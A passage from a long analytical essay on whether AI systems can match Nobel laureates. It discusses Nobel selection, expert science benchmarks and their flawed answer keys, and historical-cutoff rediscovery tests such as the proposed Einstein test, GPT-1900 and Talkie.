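The committees nevertheless have advantages over most other judges of science. They can consult experts anywhere in the world, and they can wait until other laboratories have tried to repeat the work or build on it. A former physics committee member who served eight times told Physics World that there have been "rather few" mistakes. He has an interest in thinking so, but outsiders agree. In *The Politics of Excellence*, a review of Friedman's book of the same name, Kragh (2002) accepts that some early awards were political. But he objects that most physicists would still put the laureates among the absolute elite of their subject, and that Friedman can't explain why the prize is so prestigious if it has little to do with merit.

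Citation counts are the main alternative, but the most cited papers are often not the ones the committees reward. Ioannidis and colleagues found that the typical key Nobel paper had fewer citations than 435 other publications from within a year of it. Only one Nobel paper, on the ultra-thin form of carbon called graphene, had more citations than everything else published around the same time. The more likely explanation is that citations are a poor measure of importance, though it could instead be that the committees choose badly. Scientists may stop citing a discovery once it has moved their field far ahead, and those in a field that makes little progress can go on citing the same papers for years. Citation habits also differ between fields.

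Prize committees may recognise some research originality that citations miss. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research which found that prizewinners combine ideas in more novel ways than other scientists with similar publication and citation records.

On balance, a modern Nobel Prize is strong evidence that a discovery mattered, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it didn't, as relativity shows. Prizewinning work is therefore a reasonable benchmark for the discovery reading. It is much less useful for the same-position reading, because the committees judge what somebody found, not how well another person would have done with the same ice, money and colleagues.

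### Could a machine receive one?

Under the present rules, an AI system almost certainly could not win a Nobel science prize. Nobel's will gives each science prize to "the person" who made the discovery, and the statutes refer to work by "two or three persons". The statutes don't mention machines or define a person, but it would be strange to read the word as including software. The Academy could perhaps honour the company or laboratory that built a system, but the laureate would then be the institution rather than the system.

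The rules could change. The bodies that award the prizes have five votes on an amendment, two of them held by the Academy of Sciences, and the Nobel Foundation's board can adopt a change only if it gets at least three. The word "person" in Nobel's will would still be an obstacle.

A Nobel vote about an AI system would not change how good the system is at science. The same is true of people. If Toth, the fictional biochemist, had died a month before the Academy or Assembly made its choice, she would have become ineligible, but that would not have changed how important her enzyme was or how clever she was when she found it.

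## Scores on expert-level science examinations

Anyone with access to a new AI model can give it an examination on the day it comes out, whereas specialists can take decades to decide whether a discovery deserves a Nobel Prize. Companies quote examination results at almost every launch. Three of the best-known examinations are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath Tier 4. They fit the interpretation of the laureate standard that is based on test scores.

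### GPQA Diamond

GPQA, short for "Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that PhD-level experts wrote in 2023. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right on average. The writers wanted questions that outsiders couldn't answer by searching the web. They tested the questions on other experts in the same field and on skilled people from outside it, who could use the web freely and typically spent more than half an hour on each question. According to Steel.dev, which tracks model scores, the experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. The experts' score rises to 74% if mistakes they later recognised are discounted.

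The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that best separated experts from outsiders. According to Vals AI, a company that tests models, the expert validators answered these questions correctly and at most one outsider did. Selecting questions this way raises the experts' scores, and LabIndex gives their accuracy on the subset as 81.3%. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an expert baseline of 70%. A model that scored 75% could therefore be above or below "PhD level", depending on which baseline its maker used.

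GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 96.0%, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured 96.3% for the same model. The highest score is 96.4%, from an October 2026 run of Google's Gemini 4 Argon listed in LLM Reference's *GPQA*. These three scores are within one question of each other. Vals AI has archived the benchmark because it no longer separates the best models.

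### One laureate against three fields

The outsiders' 34% is only a little better than guessing. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, a score of $s$ means that they know a fraction

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

of the answers. The outsiders knew about 12% and the experts about 53%.

A single laureate sets a low standard on a test that covers several sciences. Suppose a physics laureate takes an examination with equal numbers of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. If she gets every physics question right and does as well as the outsiders on the rest, she scores $(100 + 34 + 34)/3$, or 56%. A model that scores 96% beats her by 40 points, even if she outscores it in physics. A team of physics, chemistry and biology laureates could beat the model if each answered only the questions in their own field.

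None of the human results quoted for these examinations is identified as a laureate's, so any claim that a model outscores Nobel Prize winners is an inference from how other people did. That inference is very safe for a single laureate answering questions in several fields, but less safe for laureates answering only in their own specialities. These specialists may do much better than the typical PhD, as Roe's eminent scientists did on her tests, though many are also decades past their last examination.

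### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). Mathematics makes up 41% of the examination, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. The rest ranges from engineering to classics. Most laureates presumably could not say how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, as one question requires, or identify the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm according to the latest research on medieval pronunciation, as another does.

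Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions. Each question had to have a single, short, checkable answer that nobody could easily look up. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the others require an exact answer, which a second AI model checks against the answer key.

The organisers tried each question on several leading models before a human reviewer saw it. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. The reviewers cut these to 2,500 for the public set. The organisers keep another set private to check whether models do suspiciously well on the public one.

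A filter of this kind can create the appearance of progress. Suppose two equally good models each solve half of 1,000 questions, and whether one solves a question is unrelated to whether the other does. If the organisers keep only the 500 questions that the first model failed, it scores zero, while the second gets about 250 right and scores 50%.

The effect seems to have been small here. OpenAI's o1, one of the models in the filter, scored 8.0%. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which weren't in the filter, scored 8.5% and 7.8%, so the questions one model got wrong were mostly ones the others got wrong too. Most of the later rise is therefore probably real. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* now ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 61.4% on the text-only questions, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%.

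Reliable human scores to compare with these are hard to find. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. That figure is hard to reconcile with an audit in which experts ultimately disagreed with the official answers to about 15% of the questions. If the audit was right, an expert who answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

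FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Each problem tells the model what type of answer to give, and a program checks the answer. This makes grading quick and objective, but it excludes most of what mathematicians publish, because a program can't compare a proof with an answer key as it can a number or a formula.

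OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems, which made people suspicious of OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the company had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the original version, along with their solutions, and that Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-back ones. If the model had learned the answers in training, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. It did so on the easier tiers, 52% against 42%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

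GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% overall on Tier 4, and Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. LLM Reference lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, in a run that Epoch started on 29 September 2026, so the test can no longer show any improvement.

OpenAI's own results for three current models show how much the choice of examination matters:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
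|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 73.2% |

Astra is far ahead in mathematics but clearly behind on the broadest of the three tests. Opus 5 nearly matches Fable 5.1 on two tests and trails it by almost 15 points on the third. The models rank differently on different tests, so a single comparison between AI and laureates is unlikely to hold across subjects either.

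### Wrong answers in the answer keys

Expert questions are hard to write, and many official answers are wrong. Epoch's audit of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts. The corrections raised scores but left the models' ranking much the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, before the audit. One fault was in the grading program, which had penalized models for correct answers.

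The accuracy of Humanity's Last Exam is disputed. In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, claimed that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong. Phan and colleagues, who organised the exam, responded with their own review, which found about 18% disagreement on a similar set of questions. They attribute most of the gap to method. Their figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, but dissenters sometimes changed their minds when another reviewer found a decades-old paper that settled the matter. This is a fair point, although the organisers were judging their own exam. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

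Errors on this scale make a score harder to interpret. Suppose that 15.4% of the official answers are wrong. If Opus 5.5 got no credit on any of those questions, its 61.4% score means it solved 73% of the other questions. If it matched every wrong answer, it solved only 54% of the others. The first case is more likely, because only one of the many possible answers to a question matches the wrong official one.

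LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch that about 8% of GPQA's questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid. A model that guessed on those 16 and answered all the others correctly would score about 94%, but the best models score 96%. Epoch's estimate may be too high, or the official answer to a flawed question may often still be the most plausible option. Leakage into training data could also explain the higher scores, since the questions have been public since 2023. Differences of a point or two among the top scores are therefore almost no evidence of a difference in ability.

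### Tests that come closer to research

Epoch AI describes the old approach to benchmarks as using text-only questions that are short, easy to grade and easier for human experts than for AI. It calls this approach obsolete, gives GPQA as the typical example, and suggests relaxing one of the four conditions at a time. Two recent tests use longer tasks that researchers modelled on their own work.

OpenAI's FrontierScience has two parts. The first has 100 short-answer problems in the style of the international science olympiads, written by former medallists and national coaches. The second has 60 research tasks in physics, chemistry and biology, written by doctoral students, postdocs and professors as pieces of real projects. Each task should take a researcher at least three to five hours. One is to find the frequencies of certain waves in a magnetised plasma in which electrons move differently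 along the magnetic field and across it.

The people who wrote each research task also wrote its 10-point marking scheme. A typical item gives one point for a correct explanation of a step, half a point for a vague mention and nothing for an error. GPT-5 marks the answers, and a score of seven or more counts as success.

GPT-5.2 succeeded on 77% of the olympiad problems but only 25% of the research tasks. With less time to reason, it scored 67.5% and 18%. The 25% figure is hard to interpret because of the pass mark. A model that earned six points on every research task would score 0%, while one that earned seven on every task would score 100%, even though their work would be almost equally good. Wang and colleagues also discarded or rewrote tasks that OpenAI's own models did well on, which put those models at a disadvantage.

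Wang and colleagues didn't test any people. They point out that the tasks are so specialised that a fair human score would require an expert in each speciality. So nobody knows whether a laureate working outside her own area would beat 25%, though I would be surprised if anyone scored well across all 60 tasks. The results probably understate what current models can do, because they date from January 2026 and OpenAI left FrontierScience out of its tables for Astra.

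CritPt covers only physics. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges, each modelled on a graduate student's first independent project. The challenges are unpublished, and experts spent an average of over 40 hours reviewing each one. They break down into about 190 smaller checkpoints. Answers are arrays of numbers, symbolic expressions or short computer programs, which are very hard to guess but which a machine can check.

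Early scores were very low. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 9.1%, or six or seven challenges, and that GPT-5.1 came second with 4.9%. Those models are several generations old, and models quickly went from solving 38% of Tier 4 to solving nearly all of it, so 9.1% is not a reliable measure of what AI can do in physics now. Still, Gemini 3 Pro's results show that a model can excel at graduate-level questions and fail at most graduate-level projects.

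### From answers to research ability

Even a flawless examination would leave out much of what laureates do, starting with choosing the problem. An examiner could turn Toth's discovery into a question: "Forty yeast cultures thaw after a freezer failure and one survives. What repair mechanism could explain this?" Many good students might work out the answer. But the hard part was realising that there was something to explain, and students given the question don't have to do that.

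The answer key is also a problem, because it reflects what most experts believe at the time. If the examiner had set the same question in 1991 and asked for the most likely explanation, the official answer would have been contamination. The examiner would have marked Toth wrong and given the point to a system that repeated the majority opinion. Reviewers of expert examinations also remove questions on which experts disagree. This is sensible for a test, but it excludes the questions most likely to lead to discoveries.

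A test question also takes only minutes or hours, whereas Toth worked for eleven years. Suppose that a project consists of 100 steps, each as hard as an examination question, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time would complete it only 1.7% of the time, because $0.96^{100} \approx 0.017$. If the model caught and corrected nine in ten of its mistakes, the figure would rise to 67%. On long projects, catching errors can therefore matter more than scoring a few points higher on a test.

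Humanity's Last Exam asks models how confident they are in each answer, which gives some evidence of how well they can judge their own conclusions. Researchers need this ability because a scientist who is confident in wrong conclusions can spend years on false leads. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. GPT-4o's average calibration error was 89 percentage points, because it reported high confidence in nearly all its answers and nearly all of them were wrong. GPT-5's error was 50 points, which is better but still poor.

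Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Wang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that FrontierScience tests reasoning within a stated problem more than the ability to come up with ideas.

These objections limit what we can conclude from a high score, but a low score is more informative. A system that can't solve exam problems in a field is unlikely to make discoveries there by reasoning, although it might still do so by searching very widely, as Kitano proposes.

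### Wolf's straight-A student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the best-known case against these examinations in *The Einstein AI model*, a 2025 reply to Amodei. He started from his own career. He had been a straight-A student who could predict what would be on the test, but when he began a PhD he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, and he found it very hard to question what he had learned. He suspects that being good at school was part of the reason.

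Wolf concludes that a genius isn't a scaled-up good student. Copernicus put the sun at the centre against the accepted knowledge of his time, and Einstein assumed that the speed of light is the same for every observer, which defied common sense. Models score well on examinations such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath by finding answers that somebody already knows. On this view, training models to do well on them will produce "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's country of geniuses.

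Wolf's historical examples are weaker than his argument. Einstein failed his first entrance examination for the polytechnic in Zurich, but he was sixteen, younger than the other candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Wolf also claims that everyone had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was a bacterial immune system before two researchers saw a new use for it, which led to a Nobel Prize for gene editing. Biologists discovered the DNA sequences in the 1980s, but showed that they were part of an immune system only in 2007, five years before the prizewinning paper. The prizewinning work looks more like quick use of a recent finding than a challenge to 25 years of settled opinion.

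The test results of Roe's scientists and the SMPY children are also evidence against a strong version of Wolf's claim. His experience is real, and probably common, but good students are still much more likely than bad ones to become original scientists. This may not hold for AI models, because a test may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person.

The work models have done since Wolf wrote is better evidence. He complained that they hadn't generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published two new results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result improves a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, in which one term had not changed for over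 80 years.

Nobody could have put the number 186 in an answer key beforehand. Models weren't producing results like this when they scored in single figures on the hardest examinations, but at least one model is doing so now that scores are far higher. This suggests the scores did carry information about the ability to do new mathematics. But this is only a correlation over time, and computing power and the number of mathematicians using the models also grew over the same period.

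High scores also don't translate directly into solutions to open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 open problems. Astra, which had solved nearly everything on Tier 4, solved two of them (3%), but mathematicians had solved none.

Wolf could accept all of this without giving up his main point. He predicted that AI would soon produce proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this would not be a paradigm shift because someone else had posed the problem. Similarly, he argued that an AI playing a brilliant move in Go is answering a question set by the rules, and that matching Einstein's achievement would mean inventing a game as good as Go.

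This is a very high standard, higher than the one the Nobel committees use. Guillaume won for a nickel-steel alloy, and Halzen won for leading a detector project whose purpose physicists understood from the start. Neither had to overturn what everybody believed. A model that only answers other people's questions might match some laureates' discoveries while falling well short of Einstein. Wolf's objection is strongest against the claim that high scores show research originality. He suggested testing originality directly by giving a model the background to a recent discovery it doesn't know about and seeing whether it asks the right questions.

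## Tests that ask AI to rediscover past breakthroughs

Wolf's idea of hiding a recent discovery from a model is a form of *rediscovery test*, in which a system that has no information about a past breakthrough must reach it from what people knew before. Such a test comes closer to the same-position reading than any examination does, because the system faces a laureate's problem with the information the laureate had. Keeping the answer from the system is difficult because today's leading models were trained on text about nearly every famous discovery.

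### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the Google DeepMind chief executive who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it could derive a breakthrough like general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein produced in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

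According to NewsNowGR's Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that this would be a test of superintelligence, because Einstein was such an exception among humans. He has a point if the standard is a Nobel laureate. Hendrik Lorentz and Max Planck both won physics prizes and knew the physics of 1911 thoroughly, but neither found general relativity. Planck reportedly advised Einstein not to work on gravity. Failing the test therefore wouldn't show that an AI was less able than "a Nobel Prize winner".

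Hassabis described his test in a sentence or two, but a much more detailed protocol for an Einstein test appeared in May 2026. The developers first hand over their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a breakthrough and assembles everything known before it. The system trains only on that material and can consult it again during the test. The experts tell the system which problems scientists of the time were trying to solve, then act as its research assistants. If it asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the data. If the experiment wasn't possible, the system can design another approach, and the experts must have that experiment carried out. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it.

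This is a serious attempt to put a machine in a scientist's position, with a laboratory. Keeping the choice of breakthrough secret also stops developers from preparing a system for a specific one, such as relativity. But the test would be very expensive, because each new breakthrough requires training a new model from scratch.

The protocol warns the experts not to give hints, but one of its examples contains a large one: asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Relativity predicts this effect, and nobody measured it directly until the 1930s, so physicists before 1905 had no observations of it to explain.

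Matching equations are also doubtful evidence of rediscovery. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found none. Many physicists kept believing in the ether anyway, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts. Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. His theory eventually led to the same equations that Einstein derived in 1905 without an ether. A judge who compared only equations might therefore credit a system with discovering special relativity when it had reinvented Lorentz's ether theory.

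### What a 1911 cutoff gives away

In 1907 Einstein published the equivalence principle, the idea that nobody inside a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. In 1911 he used it to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight, and got half the right value. A system that had read everything published through 1911 would know both papers, as well as special relativity.

A model with a 1911 training cutoff would still have much to do to reach general relativity. Einstein needed four more years, mostly to find the right mathematics. But the training data would already include the equivalence principle, which he published in 1907 and which people usually have in mind when they call the theory a stroke of genius. A 1906 cutoff would be a much better test of whether a machine could have that idea.

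### Hla's GPT-1900

Michael Hla has attempted a smaller version of this test with GPT-1900, a language model with 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, describes its training. The model learned first from 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1900 text, then from physics texts, and then from example answers to physics questions. Finally, Hla used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers.

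The prompts in the last stage describe observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. The model has to work out why its physics fails. This version has a physics score of 0.58, and Hla reports that a later version did best.

That score is weak evidence of discovery. Telling the model that an observation contradicts the physics it learned is a large hint, and explaining why a theory fails is much easier than finding its replacement. Hla also chose the training step at which the score peaked, so the score is partly luck. He gives no human score for comparison.

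The training text also wasn't entirely from before 1900. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which Hla posted under the account name mhla, notes that the standard 22-billion-token model "includes some post-1900 data". That model appears to have produced the 0.58 result. Hla has also trained a separate series of models on pre-1900 text alone, which is a better basis for a test.

Even if the training text contains no modern knowledge, the rewards used in training can introduce it. A person or another model decides which answers to reward, presumably with knowledge of how the physics turned out. Suppose a model gives ten explanations of the photoelectric effect and the grader rewards the one closest to the idea that light arrives in packets. After a few hundred rounds, the model will favour explanations involving packets, even though no document in its training data mentions them.

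Hla trained a second model, *GPT-1905*, on about 40 billion tokens of text that ends just before Einstein's major papers of that year. The text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity, so GPT-1905 suits a relativity test better than GPT-1900. But the text is in English, and much of the physics that Einstein read was in German. GPT-1900 is also limited to 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, while Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity fills 31 journal pages.

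### What Talkie did and didn't test

Talkie is a larger historical model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented in April. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base*, the page from which people download the model, gives the same number. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* gives 2.6 trillion, which is ten times too many. (Chinese groups large numbers differently from English, so this may be a translation error.)

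The question in Machine Heart's headline doesn't make sense for Talkie. Einstein published general relativity in 1915 and newspapers made it famous in 1919, so the model had eleven years of writing about it to learn from. Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question only as an example of what such models might one day help to answer. They also suggest a 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and a 1942 photocopying patent as ideas a model could try to reach. Machine Heart says they examined this, but Levine and colleagues report no results for any of the three.

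They did measure how surprising Talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. The measure is

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P}{n}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to a description and $n$ is its length in bytes, roughly the number of characters. For a description of 100 characters, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 means that the model considers the text about a million times less likely. Surprise went up after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that the model's knowledge fades where it should, but finding the news less surprising isn't the same as having a new idea.

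A programming test comes a little closer. Levine and colleagues showed their historical models a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 tries per problem. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. The correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a program that encoded text by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The edit was only one character, but it suggests some grasp of reversing an operation, which is interesting in a model that has never read about computers.

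They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on web text. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. Removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did similarly well at basic language and arithmetic.

### Clean models are weak and strong models aren't clean

There may not be enough old text to train a strong model. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens, about a fifth of Talkie's supply. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. Even GPT-4, a stronger model, did poorly on GPQA. If a model at the level of the original ChatGPT failed to find general relativity, the failure would be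 weak evidence about what current systems could do in Einstein's place.

The text is also poor because it all has to come from scans. Ordinary scanning software makes so many mistakes that models learn from its output only 30% as efficiently as from copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software reads old pages better but sometimes inserts modern facts.

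Leakage can also come from misdated books or modern introductions to old texts. Talkie contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter for anachronisms. Levine and colleagues also used Claude, a present-day model, to judge Talkie's conversation during training, and an earlier version of Talkie began answering in lists, like a web article. A modern judge can probably pass on some physics in the same unintended way.

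Telling a strong modern model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is causally related to the question, as it always is in a rediscovery test. A model whose training data includes the discovery that space is curved may not mention it, but will still favor the geometry of curved surfaces, for reasons that would have seemed sound in 1911.

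So anyone who runs the Einstein test today has to choose between a model that might be able to pass and one whose pass would mean something. This may change, because old text is scarce only for models that learn as inefficiently as present ones. Someone who reads for three hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 400 million words in 25 years, and Einstein can't have read much more than that before 1905.

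### Disguised and unpublished discoveries

Other tests use modern models and are designed to hide the answer from them. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues' *AInstein* restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without their usual technical terms, so that a model can't simply match the words to a textbook. This kind of test costs little to run and works with any model. But each puzzle has to keep the structure of the original problem, and a model may recognise the problem from that alone. For instance, a puzzle about a traveller in a sealed box who can't tell whether the box is being pulled or is resting on something heavy would contain no physics vocabulary, but anyone who has read a popular book about Einstein would know the answer.

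A safer method is to use discoveries that came out after the model's training ended, which requires checking dates carefully. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on biomedical papers, uses only work that first became public after June 2026, and it dropped 95 candidate papers because earlier preprints turned up.

Searching the web can undo all this. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports tests of three models, now old, on questions about scientific results. On yes-or-no questions about results published after its training ended, Claude Sonnet was right 57% of the time without the web and 67% with it. When the researchers put a date limit on the search, its accuracy fell to 58%, so nearly all of the gain probably came from pages that contained the answer. Without the web, the three models scored between 48% and 57% on these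 questions, which is close to chance, but between 57% and 82% on multiple-choice questions. Picking a likely finding from a list seems considerably easier for them than judging whether something will turn out to be true.

*The Singularity Gate* asks for more. It has 104 open-ended questions, each about a finding that overturned the accepted view in its field and appeared after the tested models' training ended. The finding must be one that a model could in principle have reasoned its way to, and the question must not hint at it. Three AI judges, none of them among the five models tested, give each answer up to five points for its reasoning, $R$, and up to five for its outcome, $O$:

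$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{R \times O}{25}$$

Multiplying the outcome and reasoning scores penalises lucky guesses. An answer with the right outcome but only one point out of five for reasoning scores 20%, while one with three points for each scores 36%. According to The Singularity Gate's *Methodology*, no model gave a fully correct answer to any of the 104 questions. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are no longer the best available.

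The result needs some caution, partly because the paper has no named author and its section on how the questions were chosen is still a note marked "To draft". According to the note, a second check after the first round of editing had a disagreement rate of about 26%, and AI agents checking their own work tend to miss leakage. Multiplying the scores for the two halves doesn't protect against leakage either, since a model that had seen the published abstract could get full marks for both. No model got full marks for both, so leakage can't have been severe, but it could have raised the partial scores.

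A bigger problem is that a model's failure on these tests is hard to interpret. People often make discoveries without being able to predict other people's, which undermines the paper's claim that a model that can't predict known findings can't be expected to produce new ones. Toth, the fictional biochemist, found her enzyme by studying a single culture, and would have been very bad at predicting what 104 other laboratories were about to announce. Without scores from working scientists, nobody can tell whether the models did badly or the questions were nearly impossible.

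### Invented worlds

A third way to keep the answer secret is to invent it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether they can find simple theories that explain them. For example, a simulated solar system could have gravity that weakens slightly faster with distance than in ours, and light that slows down near heavy bodies. The AI could launch probes, time their signals and propose a theory. No book contains the answer, and researchers can make a new world whenever an old one leaks.

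Human scientists could take the same test. A dozen physics laureates could each get the same world, the same number of probes and a month to work on it. This is the most practical way I can see to apply the same-position reading. The same comparison wouldn't work with a historical discovery such as relativity, because every living physicist already knows about it.

The weakness of these invented worlds is that their designers have to think of the hidden laws themselves. A system that has seen a hundred of them may learn to guess what kinds of laws the designers tend to hide. Anyone taking the test also knows that there is a law to find and that somebody thought it could be found, an assurance Einstein didn't have when he worked on gravity.

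The paper points out that if AI could find simple theories in artificial worlds and rediscover old ones, but still produced nothing comparable in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complicated, or too hard to test, for anybody to find.

### Many attempts and a judge who knows the answer

If a historical model has a 1% chance of producing the right theory on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. A judge who knows general relativity will spot the right theory at once, but a physicist in 1911 would have had 500 theories and no way to tell which to believe. Measuring the bending of light would have helped, but that took an eclipse, and astronomers first succeeded in 1919.

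Letting a system make many attempts is less of a problem in Levine and colleagues' programming test, because running a program shows whether it works. A fair test of theories should make the system choose one answer and defend it, or at least rank its answers before the judge sees them.

A judge who knows which theory prevailed can also be unfair to the system. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity and simpler than Einstein's. It got Mercury's orbit wrong, but a sensible physicist could still have preferred it in 1914. A system that produced Nordström's theory would fail the Einstein test, even though it matched some of the best theoretical work of the time.

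### Choosing only the questions that paid off

Rediscovery tests draw on famous breakthroughs, so every puzzle in them has a revolutionary answer. Real research also includes puzzles that existing theories can solve. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. He later found that Mercury was off course too, and again suggested an unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury was off course because Newton's theory of gravity was wrong.

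A test made up of great breakthroughs would include the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which relativity explained and Newton's theory of gravity could not, but leave out the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, which Newton's theory could explain once Neptune was taken into account. A system that rejected Newton's theory whenever an observation seemed to conflict with it would pass this test. The same system would have rejected relativity in 2011, when physicists in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. They later traced the result to a badly connected cable.

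Suppose that out of 100 strange results, five are real discoveries and 95 are mistakes. A system that calls every result a discovery would be wrong about 95 of them, while a system that calls every result a mistake would be right 95% of the time but miss all five discoveries. Toth's colleagues roughly followed the second approach when they blamed contamination for her living culture. Only a test that includes both kinds of result can distinguish good judgement from either habit. It would need to include forgotten puzzles that led nowhere, which are harder to find than famous ones because people wrote less about them.

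### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, the company Hassabis runs, argues that language models lack something they would need to pass even a fair test. He starts from a letter that Einstein wrote to his friend Maurice Solovine in 1952, with a sketch of how discovery works. In the sketch, scientists begin with experience and jump to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. They then deduce consequences and check them against experience. Einstein thought that no logical path led from experience to the axioms.

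Zahavy matches the sketch to three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Induction finds patterns in data, and deduction draws out what follows from given rules. Abduction invents a cause that would explain something surprising. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* sets out his case in detail. He thinks language models are already good at induction, are quickly mastering deduction, and can manage ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the illness that best fits the symptoms. But he thinks they can't invent a cause for which no description exists yet. He concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if somebody gave it Einstein's assumptions.

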